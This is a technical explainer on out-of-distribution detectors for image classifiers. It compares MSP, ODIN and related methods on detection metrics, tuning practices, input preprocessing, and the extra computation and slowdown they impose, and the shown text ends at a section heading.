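# Hidden costs of out-of-distribution detectors: input preprocessing, inference slowdown and loss of classification accuracy

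## What out-of-distribution detectors do and what they can cost

An out-of-distribution detector is an addition to a classifier that flags inputs unlike the classifier's training data. Researchers have mostly built and tested detectors on image classifiers, though the methods also work on text and speech. Some detectors multiply the computation needed for every answer, and others make the classifier less accurate at its ordinary task. The metrics that papers usually use to rank detectors don't measure either effect.

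A classifier that sorts photographs into ten kinds of animal will name an animal even when given a photograph of a car, because it has no "none of these" option. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) use a car among animals as an example of this problem in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark that runs about forty methods under common rules. Photographs of the ten animals are in-distribution (ID) inputs, and the car is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input because it belongs to none of the classes. A blurred photograph of a dog is still ID if "dog" is one of the classes. The detector has to let the dog through and reject the car before anyone acts on the classifier's answer.

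### The simplest score

A detector gives each input a score and compares that score with a threshold. It accepts inputs at or above the threshold as ID and rejects the rest as OOD. Detectors compute the score in different ways, and the one that takes the least computation is to reuse something the classifier has already computed.

A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁ to zₙ into probabilities that add up to one:

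pₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

The classifier's answer is the class with the largest probability. That probability is called the maximum softmax probability (MSP), and *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed it as a detection score. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper also coined the term "out-of-distribution detection".

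MSP is based on the idea that a network tends to spread its probability more thinly over an unfamiliar input. This doesn't always happen, partly because the exponential function exaggerates small differences between logits. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the top class gets 67% of the probability. If its logit rises from 2 to 4, it gets 94%.

### Ten images, two metrics

Suppose ten photographs reach the animal classifier, five of them ID and five OOD, and MSP gives them these (invented) scores:

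| Photograph | Kind | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | ID | 0.99 |
| Horse | ID | 0.97 |
| Dog | ID | 0.93 |
| Car | OOD | 0.90 |
| Frog | ID | 0.88 |
| Bicycle | OOD | 0.70 |
| Chair | OOD | 0.61 |
| Deer in fog | ID | 0.52 |
| Road sign | OOD | 0.45 |
| Brick wall | OOD | 0.30 |

No threshold separates the two kinds perfectly, so someone has to decide which mistakes to tolerate. The usual convention is to set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, which means it rejects one in twenty, however good it is. With five animals, accepting four gives 80% and accepting five gives 100%, so the threshold has to drop until all five are accepted to reach at least 95%. The deer has the lowest score of the five, which puts the threshold at 0.52. The car, the bicycle and the chair also pass, so the detector wrongly accepts three of the five OOD photographs. This gives an FPR95 of 60%,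 where FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted when the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, and lower values are better.

A user willing to reject the deer could raise the threshold to 0.88. The acceptance rate would then be 80%, and the car would be the only OOD photograph accepted, or 20% of the OOD set.

AUROC, the other common metric, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. With five of each, there are 25 pairs to compare. The cat, the horse and the dog each score higher than all five OOD photographs, the frog scores higher than four, and the deer scores higher than two. The ID input therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, or 84%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", which plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share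 of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold moves. The area under this curve equals the pairwise probability.

Neither metric depends on how common OOD inputs are, but their frequency matters a great deal in practice. If one photograph in a hundred is OOD, a detector with an FPR95 of 60% that processes 10,000 photographs will reject 495 of the 9,900 animals and 40 of the 100 OOD photographs, so more than nine in ten rejections are false alarms. Hendrycks and Gimpel themselves warned that AUROC is less than ideal when one kind of input is much rarer than the other.

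### Which inputs count as positive

FPR stands for "false positive rate", but papers define "positive" differently. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), who introduced the detector ODIN in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, count ID inputs as positive, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts, such as a car. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive in OpenOOD, so a false positive is an ID input that the detector rejects, such as an animal.

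The two rules give different results for the same ten scores. Under OpenOOD's rule, the detector must catch at least 95% of the OOD photographs, which here means all five. To catch the car, which scored 0.90, it must also reject the frog and the deer, so the FPR95 is two animals in five, or 40%, compared with 60% under the other rule. In *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023) found papers that cite one another but switch between the two calculations without explanation, and proposed the separate names FPR95-ID and FPR95-OOD. AUROC doesn't have this problem because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel pointed out, swapping the roles of in-distribution and OOD images and reversing the sign of the score leaves the outcome of every pairwise comparison unchanged.

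From here on, ID inputs are the positive class and FPR95 has the same meaning as in the ten-image example. This convention is still in use, for example in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). Other papers may define FPR95 differently, so values from two papers are comparable only if their definitions match.

### How good the free score is

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested MSP by feeding random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits. On average, the network gave 91% probability to some digit, which is absurdly high for noise. Real digits tended to score even higher, though, so the score was still useful for telling them apart from noise, with an AUROC of 90%. The AUROC was 95% for a network trained to classify CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, with pictures of scenes as the OOD inputs. It fell to 61% when a network that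 labels parts of speech in newspaper text had to pick out words from weblogs, which read much like newspapers.

OpenOOD gives a later and broader comparison. Zhang and colleagues ran MSP and eighteen other detectors on the same trained network, using ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. On OOD images that are easy to tell apart from ImageNet's classes, fourteen of the eighteen had a higher AUROC than MSP, and the best reached 95.7%, compared with 85.2% for MSP. On OOD images that are hard to tell apart, only six did better than MSP, and the best reached 78.2%, compared with 76.0%. So a more elaborate detector may improve detection a lot or very little, depending on what the OOD inputs look like, and anyone choosing one ought to know its drawbacks.

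### Forward and backward passes

Most of a detector's overhead depends on how often it runs the network and in which direction. One run from input to output is a forward pass. Below, F stands for the computation in one forward pass, which is a convenient unit because every classification needs one anyway. A finer unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication.

MSP adds almost no computation to the forward pass. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026), which proposes its own detector, counts the extra operations that several methods need on ResNet-50, a widely used image network. Its figures imply that the forward pass takes about 8 billion operations per image and that MSP adds about 3,000, or roughly three for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. This is an increase of less than 0.0001%. MSP also stores no extra data.

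A backward pass starts from the output and works back through the layers to compute gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a given weight or input pixel changed slightly. A plain classifier needs backward passes only during training, but some detectors also run one for every input at test time. ODIN, the best-known example, uses the gradient to adjust an image's pixels before scoring it, a step called input preprocessing.

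A backward pass usually takes about 2F, twice the computation of a forward pass. In the forward pass, a layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. In the backward pass, it needs two multiplications of about the same size, one to compute the gradient for its own weights and one to pass the gradient to the previous layer. Epoch AI's *backward forward FLOP ratio*, an analysis of training compute, gives a range of one to three times the forward pass, with two as the typical case. If a detector needs only the gradient for the pixels and the software skips the weight gradients, the backward pass takes closer to F.

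### Detectors added afterwards and detectors trained in

MSP and ODIN are post-hoc detectors, which work on an already trained classifier without changing its weights. A training-based detector requires special training or fine-tuning of the classifier, which may involve a different loss function (the quantity that training minimises) or extra "outlier" images from outside the classes, on which the network learns to make low-confidence predictions.

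The division is a rough guide to a detector's drawbacks. A post-hoc detector requires no special training but usually adds computation for each input, from MSP's 3,000 operations to several forward passes. A training-based detector requires much of its extra work before deployment, and its new training objective may reduce classification accuracy. However, a post-hoc detector that alters the activations (the numbers passing between layers) can also change the classifier's answers if the system reads its answer from the altered run. Some training-based detectors also preprocess their inputs, which adds computation after deployment. Macêdo and Ludermir (2021), in *Enhanced Isotropy Maximization Loss*, call the two approaches complementary, since a post-hoc score can be used with a specially trained network.

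### What the metrics leave out

Extra computation is the easiest drawback to measure because it does not depend on the machine. Users notice delay, which does. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026), a benchmark in the neighbouring field of spotting defects in factory images, timed detectors on two small computers of the sort that might sit beside a production line. One method needed 3.7 seconds per image on the first machine and did not fit into the graphics memory of the second. The benchmark treats such a method as unusable whatever its detection metrics. The fastest method on the first machine was also of no use, because its AUROC was close to chance.

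Energy use rises with computation, and it matters most when a device runs on a battery or a service handles many inputs. Macêdo and Ludermir stress that a deployed classifier may run thousands or millions of times. If a system classifies a million photographs a day, a detector that needs one extra forward pass per photograph adds a million passes a day.

Some detectors also increase memory use. A detector that computes gradients has to keep many of each layer's activations for the backward pass, whereas a plain forward pass can discard most of them once later layers have used them. *Secure On-Device Video OOD Detection Without Backpropagation* (2025) states that computing gradients is beyond the capacity of many edge devices, such as the computers in autonomous vehicles and medical equipment. Other detectors compare each input with stored features of the training images, and for ImageNet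 these features can take up about 10 gigabytes. Using outlier images during training doubles the graphics memory required, according to Macêdo and Ludermir.

The remaining drawback is a classification accuracy drop, meaning that the network classifies ID inputs less accurately than the same network trained and run normally. Macêdo, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call this drop harmful because classification is usually the system's purpose. Macêdo and Ludermir add that OOD inputs may be rare, in which case the drop affects nearly every input while the better detection helps with only a few.

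FPR95 and AUROC don't measure these costs, because both are calculated only from a list of scores. In the ten-image example, the FPR95 would still be 60% and the AUROC 84% if each score had taken four times as long to compute, or if the classifier had accepted the cat and called it a dog. Benchmarks report only some of these costs. OpenOOD's main table lists ID accuracy next to AUROC but has no column for time, energy or memory.

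Much of the side-by-side comparison of these costs comes from David Macêdo and his co-authors at the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil. Their 2020 paper tabulated each method's "side effects", Macêdo and Ludermir extended the table to more detectors a year later, and *Distinction Maximization Loss* (2022) repeated the complaint that some detectors lower accuracy and others slow inference. The tables serve to recommend the group's own loss functions, which are listed as having no side effects. The 2021 version also shows only whether a cost is present, not how large it is, and counts an accuracy drop only if it exceeds one percent. A detector that lowers a classifier's accuracy from 95.0% to 94.2% would get the same entry as one that leaves it unchanged.

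## How input preprocessing works and when it helps

ODIN, the detector that introduced input preprocessing, modifies MSP in two ways. It divides the logits by a constant called the temperature, and it alters the image slightly before computing the score. The division takes almost no computation, but altering the image takes a backward pass and a second forward pass, so it matters which change is responsible for ODIN's results.

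### ODIN step by step

For each test image x, ODIN does the following:

1. It runs the network once to get the logits f₁(x) to f_N(x) for the N classes and the predicted class, written ŷ.
2. It divides the logits by the temperature T and applies the softmax: Sᵢ(x; T) = exp(fᵢ(x)/T) / [exp(f₁(x)/T) + … + exp(f_N(x)/T)]. With T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax.
3. It runs a backward pass to find the gradient of log S_ŷ(x; T) with respect to the pixels.
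4. It moves every pixel value by a small amount ε: x̃ = x − ε · sign(−∇ₓ log S_ŷ(x; T)). The two minus signs cancel, so a pixel gets brighter if that raises the score and darker if that does.
5. It runs the network again on the altered image x̃ and takes the largest Sᵢ(x̃; T) as the score.
6. It compares the score with the threshold.

The change is far too small to see. Liang and colleagues often used ε = 0.0014, which, for pixel values from 0 to 1, is about a third of one brightness level in an ordinary 256-level image.

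Input preprocessing reverses an earlier method for making adversarial examples, which moved pixels along the gradient to lower the score of the correct class and make a network err. ODIN instead raises the score of whichever class the network has already picked, right or wrong, so it needs no label. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021) points out that ODIN uses the gradient only to alter the image, and that the score still comes from the network's output. The paper's own detector, GradNorm, computes its score from the gradients themselves.

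### Why such a small step changes the score

For a small enough step, the change in log S is roughly the sum, over all pixel values, of the gradient times the change in that value. Each value moves by ε in the direction of its own gradient, so every term is positive and nothing cancels:

log S_ŷ(x̃; T) ≈ log S_ŷ(x; T) + ε · ‖∇ₓ log S_ŷ(x; T)‖₁

The last factor is the L1 norm of the gradient, which is the sum of its absolute values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each), and that many tiny contributions can add up to a noticeable change.

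The formula also shows that the score rises for every input, including OOD ones, so the step improves detection only if the scores of ID inputs tend to rise more. Liang and colleagues found this on a DenseNet, a type of convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. With T = 1000, CIFAR-10 images tended to have larger gradient norms than most of the OOD images, even when the two had the same score before the step. The derivation doesn't guarantee this for other networks or datasets. If ε is too large, the approximation fails and detection gets worse.

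### What the temperature changes

A hypothetical classifier with two classes shows how the temperature affects the step. Let d be the gap between the two logits. The larger probability is then S = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)), and the rise in log S is about

ε · (1 − S) · ‖∇ₓd‖₁ / T

In this example, an ID input has S = 0.99 at T = 1 and a gap whose gradient has a norm of 1,000. An OOD input has S = 0.70 and a gradient norm of 500, and ε is 0.001.

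| | ID input | OOD input |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in log S at T = 1 | 0.001 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.01 | 0.001 × 0.30 × 500 = 0.15 |
| Rise in log S at T = 1000 | 0.001 × 0.5 × 1,000 / 1,000 = 0.0005 | 0.001 × 0.5 × 500 / 1,000 = 0.00025 |

At T = 1 the OOD input gains fifteen times as much as the ID input, because the ID input's score S is already 0.99 and the factor 1 − S is close to zero. At T = 1000 both inputs have probabilities close to 0.5, so this factor is nearly the same for both. The difference in gain then comes from how strongly the logits respond to the pixels, and the ID input gains twice as much.

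The order of the two score increases has reversed, but in this example the final ranking has not. With two classes, S grows with the gap d at any temperature. The pixels also move in the same direction, so the step widens the gaps by the same amounts at every T, from about 4.6 to 5.6 for the ID input and from about 0.85 to 1.35 for the OOD input. AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the ranking, so they would not change.

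Temperature can change the ranking of images once there are three or more classes. Suppose a photograph of a dog gets logits of 10 for dog, 9 for cat and 0 for car, and an OOD image gets 6, 4 and 4. At T = 1 the dog photograph scores 0.73 and the OOD image 0.79, because the cat class takes much of the dog photograph's probability. At T = 1000 the dog photograph scores higher, at 0.3346 against 0.3338. The logits closest to the top one affect the score much more at T = 1 than at a high temperature, where the score depends on the average gap between the top logit and all the others. That gap is 5.5 for the dog photograph and 2 for the OOD image.

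Liang and colleagues found this pattern in real images. For a CIFAR-10 image of a dog, their network's logit for "dog" was close to its logit for "cat" and far above its logit for "truck", while an OOD image had one large logit and the rest bunched together. A high temperature also changes the direction of the pixel step, so that it pushes the top logit away from all the others equally instead of mainly from the nearest. The benefit of raising the temperature levels off, with little change above T = 100, and the paper proves that without the perturbation the detection error approaches a fixed value as T grows.

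### How much the perturbation adds

ODIN became well known for reducing FPR95 from 34.7% with MSP to 4.3% on the CIFAR-10 DenseNet. The OOD images were crops from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Liang and colleagues also tested the two changes separately. Raising the temperature helped without any perturbation, a well-chosen perturbation helped at T = 1, and combining them worked best overall.

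They plotted that comparison as curves, but another of their experiments gives approximate numbers. They tuned T and ε on one OOD dataset and tested the result on the others. For crops from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, the best setting they list is T = 1000 with ε = 0, which is temperature scaling and nothing else. For TinyImageNet crops it is T = 1000 with ε = 0.0014. If the transfer experiment used those same settings, its results separate the two changes. The FPR95 figures for the DenseNet are:

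| OOD images | MSP | Temperature only | Temperature and perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 40.7% | 14.9% | 7.5% |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3% | 8.1% | 13.8% |
| LSUN, resized | 33.6% | 10.4% | 4.8% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 37.2% | 12.6% | 6.3% |

Temperature scaling accounts for 28 of the 30 percentage points of the well-known improvement and adds almost no computation. The perturbation still helps on four of the five datasets, where it removes between a third and slightly more than half of the remaining errors, but it worsens detection on the LSUN crops. Temperature scaling accounts for a smaller share of the improvement on the paper's other main network, a Wide ResNet, where FPR95 on the TinyImageNet crops fell from 38.9% to 27.1% with temperature scaling alone and to 23.4% with both.

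Neither change does much when the OOD classes resemble the ID classes. Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet on 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs, and used the other 20 as OOD. ODIN lowered FPR95 only from 84.1% to 81.1%. With all 100 classes as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, FPR95 fell from 81.8% to 81.4%. A network confuses a red pepper with an apple because they look alike, and they still look alike after the image of the pepper is slightly altered.

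### The same step with other scores

Any score with a gradient can take the place of the softmax probability in the step. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) uses a distance. Its method, usually called the Mahalanobis detector, works with features, the numbers that a layer computes from an image. For each layer it stores the average features μ of every class and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance from an image to a class is then

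D(x) = (f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)

where f(x) now stands for the layer's features. At each layer the detector finds the closest class, computes the gradient of D for that class and moves the pixels to reduce the distance: x̂ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓD(x)). It runs the altered image through the network and uses the negative of the smallest distance as the layer's score. A weighted sum over the layers gives the final score. Every layer has its own altered image, which adds to the computation.

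The Mahalanobis detector has no temperature, but it has a problem similar to the one at T = 1. The gradient of a squared distance grows with the distance, so, other things being equal, the preprocessing step reduces the distance more for an OOD input far from every class than for an ID input already near one. The step helps only if the features of ID inputs respond strongly enough to pixel changes to outweigh this effect.

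*Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) keeps the direction of ODIN's step but changes the score. It writes each logit as a quotient, fᵢ(x) = hᵢ(x) / g(x), and trains the network to produce both parts, which makes it a training-based detector. The divisor g(x) lies between 0 and 1 and acts like a temperature that the network computes separately for each image. In the recommended version, hᵢ(x) is the cosine similarity between the image's features and a learned vector for class i. At test time, the detector usually adjusts the pixels to increase the largest hᵢ, then scores the image by that value alone. Generalized ODIN slightly lowers classification accuracy on some datasets.

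The gradient used for preprocessing doesn't have to come from the detection score. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output*, Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) scored inputs with a separate one-class model trained on features from an early layer, but adjusted the pixels to raise the softmax probability. On a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10, this preprocessing lowered their FPR95 for TinyImageNet from 25.6% to 15.9%. For SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, FPR95 was 8.5% with or without it.

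*Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) reports less favourable results from varying ε for ODIN, the Mahalanobis detector and a detector of its own. Perturbing the input improved all three when SVHN was the OOD set, but with LSUN, TinyImageNet and STL-10, all three did best with no perturbation (ε = 0). ODIN's early successes included LSUN and TinyImageNet, so knowing the OOD dataset is not enough to predict whether preprocessing will help.

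The same work found that larger values of ε made the detector's score worse at catching ID images that the classifier gets wrong, which some systems also use the score for. This is unsurprising, since the step raises the score of the predicted class even when the prediction is wrong.

### Choosing ε and T

ODIN's results depend on the temperature and ε, which Liang and colleagues chose using OOD images. For each OOD dataset, they set aside 1,000 images and tried ten temperatures from 1 to 1000 and 21 values of ε from 0 to 0.004. They kept the combination with the lowest FPR95 on those images and tested it on the rest of the same dataset. The best temperature was nearly always 1000, but the best ε varied more. On the DenseNet, it was 0.0014 for most OOD datasets when the ID data were CIFAR-10, and ranged from 0.0018 to 0.0038 when they were CIFAR-100. For a classifier of handwritten digits,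 it was 0.

Tuning like this assumes that the user knows what kind of OOD input will arrive. A wildlife camera might see cars, plastic bags or an animal that nobody thought to include, and its owner can't collect samples of them all in advance. A detector tuned on cars and tested on other photographs of cars has an advantage in the test that it won't have in use.

Reusing the test images to choose the settings adds a second bias. Ten temperatures and 21 values of ε make 210 combinations, and some of them will do well on a particular set of images by luck. If the true FPR95 is 5%, the value measured on 1,000 OOD images will typically be off by about 0.7 percentage points, and picking the lowest of 210 results tends to select one that is too low. Liang and colleagues avoided this second bias by testing on separate images, but they did not avoid the first.

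They argued that the choice of tuning set hardly matters, and most of the columns in their transfer experiment agree closely. The exception is the LSUN crops, where the tuned settings gave an FPR95 of 12.6% on iSUN, compared with 6.3% for settings tuned on iSUN itself. The other sets were either random noise or similar small photographs, so their agreement is weak evidence that the settings would work on a new kind of OOD input.

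Hsu and colleagues proposed a way to choose ε that needs no OOD images or class labels. They fix T at 1000 for ODIN, try six values of ε from 0.0025 to 0.08 on ID validation images, and keep the one that gives those images the highest total score. But this criterion ignores the effect on OOD inputs, whose scores may rise just as much. Also, as long as the first-order formula holds, a larger ε always gives a higher score, so the score can peak only where the formula has begun to fail. Hsu and colleagues suggest halving the chosen value in case it is too large.

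The comparison by Hsu and colleagues suggests how much ODIN had gained from tuning on OOD images. With CIFAR-10 as ID and resized TinyImageNet as OOD, ODIN had an FPR95 of 7.6% when tuned on OOD images and 48.1% when tuned on ID images alone, hardly better than the 52.6% of plain MSP. Some of that difference must have another cause, because they copied the OOD-tuned figures from the Mahalanobis paper, which used a separately trained DenseNet. With CIFAR-100 as ID, the version tuned without OOD images did better, at 40.6% against 57.4%, which tuning can't explain.

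There is no standard procedure even now, so "ODIN" in a results table can mean different things:

- *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) tried five temperatures and only a few values of ε, the largest of them 0.001. The DenseNet's best value for CIFAR-10 was higher than that.
- Abdelzad and colleagues fixed T at 1000 and tuned ε on a random 20% of the OOD images. ODIN still did worse than MSP on some random noise. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, its FPR95 for Gaussian noise was 50.1%, against 38.2% for MSP, although Liang and colleagues had reported 0% for ODIN on noise of the same kind.
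- *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025) again searched a grid of temperatures and perturbations, on networks for ImageNet.

A reader comparing such tables should check the values of ε and T, which images were used to choose them, and whether ε = 0 was among the options.

### Clean and corrupted images

*Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, published in March 2026, removes the tuning and uses ε = 0.002 throughout. It compares ODIN with MSP on five networks, each with five OOD datasets. It then repeats the comparison after damaging all the images, ID and OOD alike, with noise, blur, simulated weather or digital distortion at a high severity. The average AUROC figures are:

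| Network and ID classes | Clean: MSP | Clean: ODIN | Corrupted: MSP | Corrupted: ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 84.4% | 73.2% | 61.7% | 86.5% |
| RegNetY-16GF, ImageNet | 86.9% | 81.9% | 72.8% | 80.0% |
| WideResNet-40-2, CIFAR-100 | 75.3% | 69.5% | 61.6% | 64.5% |
| ViT-Tiny, CIFAR-100 | 79.8% | 71.2% | 57.0% | 60.5% |
| Swin-T, CIFAR-100 | 84.3% | 63.7% | 63.4% | 63.6% |

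On clean images, ODIN does worse than MSP, the score it was meant to improve, on every network. On corrupted images, it does better than MSP on four networks and about the same on the fifth, Swin-T. The reversal is by far the largest on ResNet-50, where it also appears in FPR95. MSP wrongly accepts 53.0% of clean OOD images and ODIN accepts 66.4%, but after corruption MSP accepts 84.8% and ODIN 38.1%.

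The ResNet-50 averages hide large differences between OOD datasets. On clean images, ODIN does better than MSP on ImageNet-O, a set of photographs chosen to lie outside ImageNet's classes, with an AUROC of 94.5% against 75.4%. It also does better on close-up textures. It does much worse than MSP on two sets of scenes, and worst on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, where its AUROC is 51.1%, about the same as guessing, against 91.7% for MSP. On corrupted images the pattern reverses, and ODIN's AUROC rises to 92.2% on iNaturalist and falls to 68.0% on ImageNet-O.

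The paper doesn't investigate the cause of the reversal, and several explanations are possible. On ResNet-50, the difference between the two detectors shifts by 36 percentage points, and about 23 of those come from MSP getting worse. A damaged photograph of a dog no longer gets a confident answer, so confidence becomes a poor way to distinguish it from a damaged photograph of something else.

The remaining 13 points are ODIN's own improvement. The two-class formula suggests why, if the temperature was low. On clean images, ID inputs already score near 1, so the step mostly raises the scores of the less confident OOD inputs and narrows the gap between the two groups. On corrupted images, the classifier is uncertain about every input, so the factor 1 − S no longer limits the increase for ID inputs, and the increase depends on how strongly the score responds to the pixels. This explanation is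 a guess because the description of the ODIN baseline gives ε but no temperature. At T = 1000, the factor is nearly the same for every input and the explanation fails.

GradNorm's results in the same tests somewhat support the idea that gradients stay informative when confidence stops being so. On RegNetY, its AUROC rose from 57.3% on clean images to 77.4% on corrupted ones, and it overtook MSP. On ResNet-50, its AUROC fell from 87.1% to 76.4% but stayed well above MSP's 61.7%.

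The fixed ε may also be part of the cause. An ImageNet photograph at the usual 224 × 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR image, and the rise in the score is a sum over all of them, so a step that suits one size could overshoot on the other. But ODIN also did worse than MSP on clean images with CIFAR-100 as ID, where 0.002 is in the range that Liang and colleagues found best for their DenseNet. A badly scaled step is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

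ODIN may also be more sensitive to an image's style than to its content. Hsu and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs from 173 classes. On photographs of objects from other classes, ODIN's AUROC was 69.9%, below MSP's 75.1%. On rough drawings of objects from the training classes, ODIN's AUROC was 96.4% and MSP's was 78.8%. Those drawings are still ID under the definition used here, because their classes are known, so a detector that rejects them is raising false alarms.

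This sensitivity can't explain the corrupted results directly, because the ID and OOD images there had the same kinds of damage. But it could matter when conditions are mixed, such as when a camera sees some animals in sunshine and others in fog. The closest test in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* put clean images and images with Gaussian noise in the same batches. ODIN still beat MSP, 77.7% to 67.4%, but by much less than when all the images were corrupted.

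Running ODIN on the same images with ε = 0 would separate the effect of the perturbation from that of the temperature, both in its loss on clean images and in its gain on corrupted ones. Anyone considering ODIN can make this comparison on their own data by holding the temperature at 1000 and setting ε to 0, then to a few small values. If the results with ε = 0 are about as good, the backward pass and the second forward pass are not improving detection.

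## Measuring how much input preprocessing slows inference

Even when the perturbation improves detection, users need to know how much it slows inference. Published figures for ODIN vary widely. Some papers state "at least three times", others "at least four times" or an overhead of 300%, and measured slowdowns range from 1.4-fold to more than thirteenfold. Much of this variation depends on which passes the authors counted and what they included in their timings.

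### Why the total is 3F or 4F

ODIN runs the network forward, then backward, then forward again. Each forward pass takes time F, so the total is 2F plus the time for the backward pass.

A full backward pass takes about 2F, because each layer computes one gradient for its input and another for its weights. *Sparse Weight Activation Training* (2020) counts the multiplications in convolutional layers and finds the same ratio. A fully connected layer multiplies its input by a single matrix, which takes 2·B·m·n operations in the forward pass for B inputs, each with m numbers going in and n coming out. Each of the two backward multiplications takes the same number of operations, according to *Transformed Diffusion-Wave fPINNs* (2025), a paper on solving differential equations with neural networks.

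ODIN needs the input gradients, because they carry the signal from layer to layer until it reaches the pixels. It has no use for the weight gradients, since it isn't training anything. That gives two possible totals:

| Gradients computed | First forward pass | Backward pass | Second forward pass | Total | Added to a plain inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | F | F | F | 3F | 2F (200%) |
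| Inputs and weights | F | 2F | F | 4F | 3F (300%) |

The score is the same with or without weight gradients, so a program that takes 4F wastes a quarter of its computation. This is easy to do by accident because deep-learning libraries usually compute them by default. In PyTorch, the programmer can avoid this by marking the weights as fixed or requesting only the gradient for the image.

Both totals are approximate. *Activation Map Compression through Tensor Decomposition for Deep Learning* (2024) gives a formula in which the number of operations for the input gradient grows with the size of the layer's input, while the number for the forward pass grows with the size of its output. By this formula, the input gradient would take four times as many operations as the forward pass in a layer that halves an image's height and width. Most layers in a typical network keep the size the same, so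 the average ratio is much closer to one.

The published figures fit this count fairly well. Macêdo and colleagues argue that a backward pass is typically slower than a forward pass, so three passes must take at least three times as long as one forward pass. Macêdo and Ludermir, citing that work, later wrote "at least four times" for the same three passes, which matches the 4F total. The 300% in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* is only the extra computation, a second forward pass (F) and a full backward pass (2F), so it also implies a total of 4F. For ResNet-50, the extra computation is 4,907 billion operations per batch of 200 images, or about 24.5 billion per image.

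In *Gradient Short-Circuit*, which proposes a rival detector, Gu, Qiao and Li (2025) report that ODIN uses 3.20 times as many operations as MSP, close to the 3F total. But their table gives 4.01 for a version of their own detector that makes the same three kinds of pass, even though its gradient only has to reach the last layer's features. The figures probably reflect particular implementations more than the methods themselves.

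The Mahalanobis detector can take much more than 4F, because it alters the image separately for each layer it scores. If it scores four layers, at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the network's computation, one forward pass provides the features for all four. Each layer then needs a backward pass from that layer to the pixels and another forward pass up to it. Each of these passes takes 0.25F for the earliest layer and F for the last. The total is F + 2 × 2.5F = 6F, even without computing weight gradients.

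### Timings on one GPU and one CPU

Macêdo and colleagues also timed input preprocessing. They used an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti graphics processor and an Intel i7-4790K central processor, fed the network one image at a time and averaged over the whole dataset. These are their times for CIFAR-10, with the ratios worked out:

| Network and processor | Normal inference | Preprocessing phase | Ratio | Ratio after adding a forward pass |
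|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, GPU | 11.6 ms | 39.2 ms | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| DenseNet, CPU | 18.1 ms | 242.4 ms | 13.4 | 14.4 |
| ResNet, GPU | 4.5 ms | 15.4 ms | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| ResNet, CPU | 22.3 ms | 250.4 ms | 11.2 | 12.2 |

The normal times include both classification and detection, but the others cover only the preprocessing phase. The paper doesn't specify whether that phase includes the second forward pass, which runs the altered image through the network. The fourth column gives the full slowdown if it does, and the last column gives it if it doesn't. The paper rounds the results to "about four times" on the GPU and "about ten times" on the CPU. Ten times is too low for the paper's own CPU figures, which range from 10.8 to 14.2 across the three ID datasets before any forward pass is added.

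The GPU ratios are close to those expected from the operation count, but the CPU ratios are far higher. If the phase consists of one forward and one backward pass, the DenseNet's backward pass took about 224 ms on the CPU, twelve times as long as its forward pass, even though it requires at most about twice the arithmetic. Random variation can't explain this, as the standard deviation was below 0.3 ms.

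Macêdo and colleagues don't investigate the cause. Software is a likely cause, since people often run trained networks on CPUs but seldom train large ones there, so programmers have had less reason to make the backward routines fast. Memory traffic may contribute too, because the backward pass has to fetch results that the forward pass stored. The two processors date from 2014 and 2017, and libraries have changed since, so the thirteenfold figure is a poor guide to a new machine. Still, given this result, CPU users can't assume a factor of three or four.

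Even the good agreement on the GPU is partly luck. The DenseNet took 2.6 times as long as the ResNet there, although the ResNet does more arithmetic. But the DenseNet has more layers, 100 against 34, and when a GPU processes one tiny image at a time, it spends much of its time starting operations rather than carrying them out. *Energy-Efficient Deep Learning Without Backpropagation* (2025) lists this fixed launch overhead among the reasons why calculated estimates of energy use are wrong. It distorts estimates of time in the same way.

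### Newer timings

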